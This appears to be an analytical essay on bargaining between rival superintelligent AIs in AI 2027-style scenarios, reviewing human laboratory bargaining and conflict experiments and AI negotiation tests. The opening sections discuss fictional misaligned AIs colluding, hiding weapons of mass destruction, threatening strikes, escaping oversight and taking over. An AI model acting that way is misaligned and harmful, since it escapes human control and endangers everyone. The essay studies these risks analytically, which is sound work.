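Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project blog, asked how Agent-4 and Deep-2 could prove they had weapons of mass destruction without giving up the secrecy that protects them. Veld replied that the two AIs planned to strike immediately if there was no deal, so Elara-3 would have little time to disarm them. They would rather not alert Elara-3 at all, but they accept the risk because their odds of takeover are poor.

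His answer depends on the talks being short. If Elara-3 could prolong them for a few weeks while American agencies looked for the viruses, the threat would weaken every day. The later treaty relies on massive surveillance to keep Agent-4 from adding to its stockpile, so some detection must be possible.

The same reader doubted that other countries would sign a treaty in which America gives up its advantage for no visible reason. Veld agreed that they would be suspicious but thought they would sign anyway, because their alternatives would be war or powerlessness and all the AIs, which are superhuman at persuasion, would be urging them to accept.

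In a separate exchange in the AI Futures Project comments about the bargain between Deep-1 and Agent-4, a reader suggested that Agent-4 would take control of the merged system because it is more intelligent, so Deep-1 should start cautiously. Veld answered that the people at DeepCent trust Deep-1 more than an American model and could still shut Agent-4 down. Deep-1 is also desperate, because America's compute means Deep-1 will lose by default. Agent-4 has somewhere else to escape to, so it can refuse to help unless Deep-1 cooperates fully.

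By this account, Agent-4 does well because it has an outside option, while Deep-1 has little hope on its own. That would justify a large share for Agent-4, perhaps even more than Deep-2's. In his footnote, Veld instead cites the compute and powerful government that Deep-2 has in December. He conceded that a more gradual merger would probably have been more rational, and that he was "not exactly sure how the game theory would play out". This is the part of the scenario he would most want to expand.

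One reader thought that countries would destroy chip factories to slow their rivals, which could erode the compute advantage behind America's position. Veld expected countries to prefer cyberattacks that damage chips over bombing, and in an earlier draft such attacks slowed AI progress by about 10%. He considered writing a separate scenario about an attack on Taiwan.

### How settled is the authors' view?

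Both scenarios end with the same kind of deal, enforced by Consensus-1. The similarity is weak evidence that real AIs would settle this way, because Veld borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. He tried an ending without it and one where it protected the interests of many nations, and both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether that reflects something real or his own lack of imagination.

The percentages are much less settled. Veld considers it just as plausible that the deal collapses and a world war follows, and says he chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo says events unfold a bit too fast and too optimistically, but he takes the scenario seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and "won everything", or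 that a third world war might have broken out. He adds that he hadn't thought carefully before about whether two misaligned AIs would cooperate in these circumstances.

Part of the gap between "most" and 25% could come from timing. Elara-3 bargains in December 2027 with a narrow lead, while Safer-4 bargains in July 2028, after America has had seven more months to pull ahead. But under Nash's solution, even an American side with no military advantage would get half of space against a single opponent, or a third against two opponents that could each ruin everything. The rest of the gap must come from how much the American side fears a war, and *AI 2027* portrays Safer-4's overseers as much less afraid of one.

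## What do experiments with people and AI models show about strength and shares?

Nobody can run a bargaining experiment with two superintelligences, but economists have often watched people divide money when one of them would do better than the other without a deal. The agreements tend to favour the stronger side by less than Nash's solution predicts, and many people settle on an equal split unless the stronger side could get more than half on its own. Tests in which AI models haggle over prices can show which model negotiates better, but they can't show how much military strength helps in a deal, because neither side can attack the other.

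These experiments test whether the bargaining rules describe anyone's behaviour, and which assumptions the results depend on. They can't predict what the AIs in *AI 2027* would get, because the people in them play for small sums, care about fairness and make mistakes, while the AIs bargain over galaxies and may care only about their own share.

### Can a side use an option it wouldn't take?

Under Nash's formula, applied to the war payoffs, a side gets a larger share for having a better alternative to a deal even if it would never use that alternative, while under the outside option principle the alternative matters only if the side would really take it. Binmore and colleagues tested both methods in a laboratory, and the outside option principle predicted the deals better. That is some support for the 50/50 split between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 under Culp's odds, where war is worth only 40%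 of the spoils to Agent-5.

*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) casts doubt on this result. The experiment varied players' outside options, the loss from delay, the risk that talks end and which side moves first. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to change more when the theory implied that a change in the rules should matter more.

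### Half the predicted response

Under Nash's solution, if both sides value money equally, the gap between their shares in a deal should equal the gap between what they would get without one. Under Culp's odds, war is worth 40% to Agent-5 and 10% to DeepCent-2, a gap of 30 points, and the 65/35 deal has the same gap.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had people bargain with randomly drawn disagreement payoffs (what each player gets if they reach no deal) that both players knew. People responded only about half as much as the theory predicts to changes in their own disagreement payoff and their opponent's. The shortfall persisted in late rounds and when the stakes changed moderately. Risk aversion couldn't explain it, but a simple model in which people also care about what the other player gets could.

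If the two AIs behaved like these people, Culp's odds would give a gap of about 15 points instead of 30, or a split of 57.5/42.5.

The response isn't always so weak. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), players earned their disagreement payoffs by doing a simple, repetitive task. About a quarter of the time, one player's disagreement payoff was more than half the money available, so that player would get less from an equal split than by disagreeing.

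The players bargained in one of two ways. In a Nash demand game, both demand a share at the same time, and they get their disagreement payoffs if their demands add up to more than the whole. In unstructured bargaining, either player can make and accept offers until time runs out.

People used their advantage least in the demand game when an equal split was still better for both players than no deal. They used it more in unstructured bargaining, and even more when one player's disagreement payoff was above half the total. They used it about as fully as Nash's solution predicts only when the bargaining was unstructured and one player's disagreement payoff was above half.

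In the example with a 90% win probability and 30% destruction, war is worth 63% of the spoils to the American AI, so an equal split would be worse for it than fighting and would not appeal as a compromise. Two AIs that can exchange many offers are also closer to unstructured bargaining than to a game in which each side makes a single demand. The human results therefore suggest a split near Nash's 78/22 in that example, and one more equal than Nash's under Culp's odds.

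An older experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), recounted by Anbarci and Feltovich, doesn't fit this pattern. One person in each pair could get roughly 80% of the money without any agreement, yet many pairs split it equally, leaving that person with less. But the pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the deal together. In a 1985 follow-up, people exploited their position only if they felt they had earned it and the instructions made clear that doing so was acceptable. The instructions mattered more than the feeling of having earned it.

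People also seem to favor equal splits in particular. In an experiment by Güth and colleagues, also described by Anbarci and Feltovich, a proposer chose between demanding 85% and one fixed alternative. Proposers demanded 85% much less often when the alternative was 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. Generosity alone can't explain this, because demanding 45% would leave the other player with more.

Superintelligences might have no use for fairness, but they might still need an obvious split to coordinate on. An equal split is more obvious than 57.5/42.5, but Nash's solution and the proportional split are also obvious to anyone who knows the theory.

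### Bargaining before an actual fight

In the experiments above, players receive a fixed payment if negotiation fails. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) made people fight for the prize instead, which is closer to the situation of the two AIs. In their main experiment, 288 students from Munich universities each played 30 rounds against randomly chosen opponents, for a prize of 549 points, worth about €11. Three randomly chosen rounds counted towards each student's pay.

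If two players failed to agree, both bought "effort", and each one's chance of winning was that player's share of the total effort, which is Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1. A unit of effort cost the stronger player 4 points and the weaker player 5 when their strengths were nearly equal, and 2 and 7 when they were very unequal. Neither player got back what they spent, so fighting wasted part of the prize.

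In theory both players spend the same number of points on the fight, but the same points buy the stronger player more effort. Because their losses are equal, Nash's solution gives each player a share equal to their probability of winning. The experiment therefore can't distinguish Nash's solution from a proportional split, but it can distinguish both from the outside option principle with equal patience, which gives the stronger player half, or the value of fighting if that is more.

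The next table compares these predictions with the results when the two players made simultaneous demands. Shares are percentages of the prize, with the stronger player's listed first.

| | Nearly equal strengths | Very unequal strengths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted win probability of the stronger player | 56% | 78% |
| Predicted value of fighting | 31 and 20 | 60 and 5 |
| Nash's solution and proportional split | 56/44 | 78/22 |
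| Outside option principle, equal patience | 50/50 | 60/40 |
| Average shares when the players agreed | 49 and 49 | 57 and 32 |
| Pairs that failed to agree and fought | 27% | 53% |

When players had nearly equal strengths, the stronger player's small advantage disappeared. Players demanded half in two thirds of cases, and 46% of pairs split the prize equally. When strengths were very unequal, only 13% of demands were for half, and fewer than 1% of pairs split the prize equally. The stronger player's share rose, but the gap between the shares was about 24 points, less than half of the 56 that Nash's solution predicts.

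When players with very unequal strengths agreed, the weaker one took the entire surplus. The stronger one got 312 points on average, slightly less than the 319 that stronger players got from fighting. The weaker one got 178 points, while weaker players who fought averaged 3. The same happens in the earlier calculation, where an American AI with a 90% chance of winning gets only the 63% it expects from war.

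These averages support the outside option principle less well than they seem to, because they cover only the pairs that agreed, and a player who asked for a lot was less likely to be in one. About a quarter of the stronger players' demands were above 427 points, their share under Nash's solution. A demand that high could succeed only if the weaker player asked for less than 122 points, and nearly nine in ten of the weaker players' demands were above 122. The stronger players who asked for the most mostly ended up fighting, so their demands don't appear in the average deal.

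Very unequal players who reached agreement also claimed only 89% of the prize, compared with 98% for nearly equal players, because each had to guess what the other would demand. Including fights, the weaker player averaged about 85 points a round and the stronger about 315. Nash's solution would have given them 122 and 427.

The unequal treatment is more relevant to *AI 2027*. Anbarci and Feltovich's players shared the surplus roughly equally when the stronger one had an alternative worth more than half, while the Munich players left nearly all of it to the weaker side. This is mostly because they bargained differently. The Munich players each made a single demand, and in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment such demands also gave the stronger side less than theory predicts. Agent-5 should expect part of the surplus if it can talk at length with DeepCent-2, but the Munich result is the better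 guide if each has to commit to a demand before knowing the other's, as in a commitment race.

### Why do weak players choose to fight?

In another version of the Munich experiment, the laboratory proposed Nash's solution instead of letting players make demands, and each player accepted or refused it. Players could always expect to lose money by refusing, yet 34% of pairs with nearly equal strengths fought, as did 36% of pairs with very unequal strengths.

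The weaker players caused most of these fights. When strengths were very unequal, 33% of the weaker players refused their offer of 122 points, while 9% of the stronger players refused their offer of 427. Refusals by the weaker players fell to about 20% in later rounds, so some were probably mistakes. Others may have been deliberate, because accepting the smaller share guarantees ending up behind, while fighting offers at least a small chance of ending up ahead. Herbst and colleagues connect this to the "desperado effect" in evolutionary biology, in which animals that always yield to stronger rivals always lose, so some do better by taking a risk.

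A weaker AI would fight for this reason only if it cared about beating its rival. An AI that wants as much of space as possible has no reason to turn down a guaranteed 22% for a small chance of everything. But if DeepCent-2's training had given it even a mild dislike of coming second, Safer-4 would have to offer it more than its share under Nash's solution, or risk a war.

The weaker players may also have been too optimistic. Players had an on-screen calculator, and the numbers they entered give some idea of how much effort they expected from their opponents. When strengths were very unequal, the weaker players' entries implied a 42% chance of winning, about twice the 22% that theory predicts. The stronger players' entries implied 60%, below the predicted 78%. Not everyone used the calculator, so this is a rough measure.

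The people in these fights also spent more than theory predicts. After failed demands, the two sides together used up 56% of the prize when they were nearly equal in strength and 41% when they were very unequal, compared with predictions of 49% and 35%. The extra waste should have made a deal more attractive, but the players didn't settle more often.

### Does a calculated split prevent war?

Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the deal in AI 2027's slowdown ending to a game-theoretic calculation. In a Munich laboratory experiment, proposals calculated this way reduced fighting when players' strengths were very unequal. Players who could only accept or refuse the proposals fought in 36% of rounds, while players who chose their own demands fought in 53%.

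The reverse held when strengths were nearly equal. Demands led to war in 27% of rounds and proposals in 34%. Herbst and colleagues suggest that people disagree about the appropriate split, with some stronger players insisting on Nash's solution and some weaker players insisting on half. A fixed proposal offends one group or the other. If players choose their own demands, they fight only when a player from one group meets a player from the other.

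When the experimenters offered an equal split to players of nearly equal strength, fighting didn't fall, because 35% of the stronger players turned it down. When they offered Nash's solution instead, 30% of the weaker players refused. If these players refused on principle, only about one pair in ten would match a stronger player who rejects an equal split with a weaker player who rejects Nash's solution. Demands led to fights almost three times as often as that, so disagreement about principles can't be the whole explanation. Many players must also have misjudged what the other would ask for, or gambled on the other giving way.

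The experimenters also deliberately proposed splits that didn't match the players' relative strength. When they offered very unequal players a split designed for nearly equal ones, the stronger player's share was 305 points, less than the 332 expected from a fight, yet only 45% of the stronger players refused. When they offered nearly equal players the split meant for very unequal ones, 62% of the weaker players refused 122 points, although a fight was worth only about 108 to them in theory.

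In a further test, players could see the calculated split but could still demand whatever they wanted. With very unequal strengths, they fought in 51% of rounds, hardly less than the 53% without the suggestion. So the calculation helped only when it was the only deal available. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could both compute Nash's solution perfectly and still demand more. They would first need to agree to consider only the calculated split, and the stronger AI might see no reason to accept that limit.

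### Arms races and changing prospects

The Munich students had fixed strengths, but players in a laboratory arms race described by Abbink (2019) could spend money on weapons in every round. Whoever had more weapons could pay to strike, which wiped out almost all of the victim's earning potential and ended its ability to strike back. A balance of power was effective in keeping the peace. Trade that benefited both players lowered the risk of a strike but didn't necessarily stop the arms race.

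This agrees with the higher rate of fighting between very unequal players in Munich when they chose their own demands, but the reasons differ. A lead in the arms race makes a strike possible, whereas in Munich it makes it harder for two people to guess compatible demands. Neither result is much evidence about Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 unless a war between them would be as one-sided as Abbink's strikes. If China's nuclear weapons could survive an attack, a large American lead in chips wouldn't make a war that one-sided.

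Abbink also found that hiding weapons strengthened deterrence, which seems at odds with the argument that secrets cause wars. One explanation is that a player who can't see the other's stockpile can't be sure their own is larger. Secrecy can therefore discourage a surprise attack but make it harder to agree on a split, because a side that hides its weapons can't easily prove that it deserves a larger share.

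The economist Marie Claire Villeval and her co-authors ran a game in which players chose between keeping the status quo and challenging a rival while their economic prospects were declining, constant or growing. Conflict was most common when prospects declined and least common when they grew. A survey about relations between the United States and China supported the idea that the results apply outside the laboratory.

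The economy in *AI 2027* grows enormously, which on this evidence should encourage peace. But in Powell's model, growth can make an early attack more attractive to a side whose strength is falling quickly, because a richer future gives it more to lose by waiting. Villeval's team also needed psychological costs and reciprocity (the tendency to answer kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility) to explain the players' choices, so AIs without those motives might not become more peaceful when their prospects improve.

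### Negotiating skill is not fighting strength

In the Munich experiment, the computer randomly reassigned the roles of stronger and weaker player every round. Students who were good at bargaining were equally likely to get either role, so differences between the two roles' shares came from strength.

Experiments with AI models usually vary something other than strength. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studies what happens when shoppers and shop owners let AI agents negotiate and make decisions for them. One language model acts as the buyer and another as the seller, and they bargain over the prices of real consumer products. If they fail to agree, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the product.

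In a made-up example, a seller would accept anything above $60 for a product that the buyer values at $100. One model, acting as the buyer, gets the price down to $70 and so gets three quarters of the $40 surplus. Another pays $85 and gets three eighths. If a difference like this appeared consistently, it would measure bargaining skill, and neither result depends on who would win a fight.

The person relying on the weaker model might not notice that they had done badly, because they would still see a price below $100 and a purchase worth making. To find out, they would need to see what a better negotiator got for the same product. DeepCent-2 could be in a similar position, since a share that is better than war can still be much worse than another deal it could have had. But if it knows the odds and the rules of bargaining, it can at least calculate what Nash's solution would give it and compare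 that with its share.

Strength affects the least each AI would accept, because that minimum is what it expects to get by fighting. Bargaining skill can only affect how they divide the surplus above those minimums. The next table shows the American share for wars that would destroy different fractions of the spoils, assuming the American AI has a 90% chance of winning.

| Share of the spoils that a war destroys | DeepCent-2 gets the whole surplus | They split the surplus equally | The American AI gets the whole surplus |
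| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 81% | 86% | 91% |
| 30% | 63% | 78% | 93% |
| 50% | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| 90% | 9% | 54% | 99% |

Negotiating skill can shift a side's share of the spoils by at most as many percentage points as a war would destroy. If war would destroy nothing, even a brilliant negotiator couldn't get a share larger than its chance of winning. If war would destroy almost everything, strength would guarantee very little, and a skilled AI on either side could get nearly all of the spoils.

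A skilled negotiator could also change what its rival believes about a war. The weaker Munich players seem to have thought their chances were about twice as good as they were. If Safer-4 could talk DeepCent-2 out of similar optimism, DeepCent-2 would accept less. Safer-4 would gain through persuasion, although DeepCent-2 would appear to have responded to strength.

An experiment with AI models could separate the effect of a stronger position from the effect of bargaining skill by having each pair bargain twice and swap positions. Suppose model X gets 80% when it has the stronger position against model Y, and Y gets 70% when it has the stronger position against X. The model in the stronger position then gets 75% on average, 25 points more than an equal split. X averages 55% across its two bargains (80% and 30%), so its extra skill is worth 5 points. These numbers are hypothetical, and the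 effects might not add up so neatly in practice.

War games in which AI models play rival governments would add the possibility of fighting, but their designers have to decide what each weapon does and how much a defeat matters. Such games can show whether a model tends to threaten, attack or give way under those rules, but not how decisive a lead in compute would be in a real war. A model that escalates in a game may also be following what it has learned about fiction and wargames, without trying to win.

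In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American AI has the better position and may also be the better negotiator, and the two AIs can't be made to swap places. An observer who saw only the final split couldn't tell how much of Agent-5's share came from what it could do in a war and how much came from the difference in the two AIs' bargaining skill.
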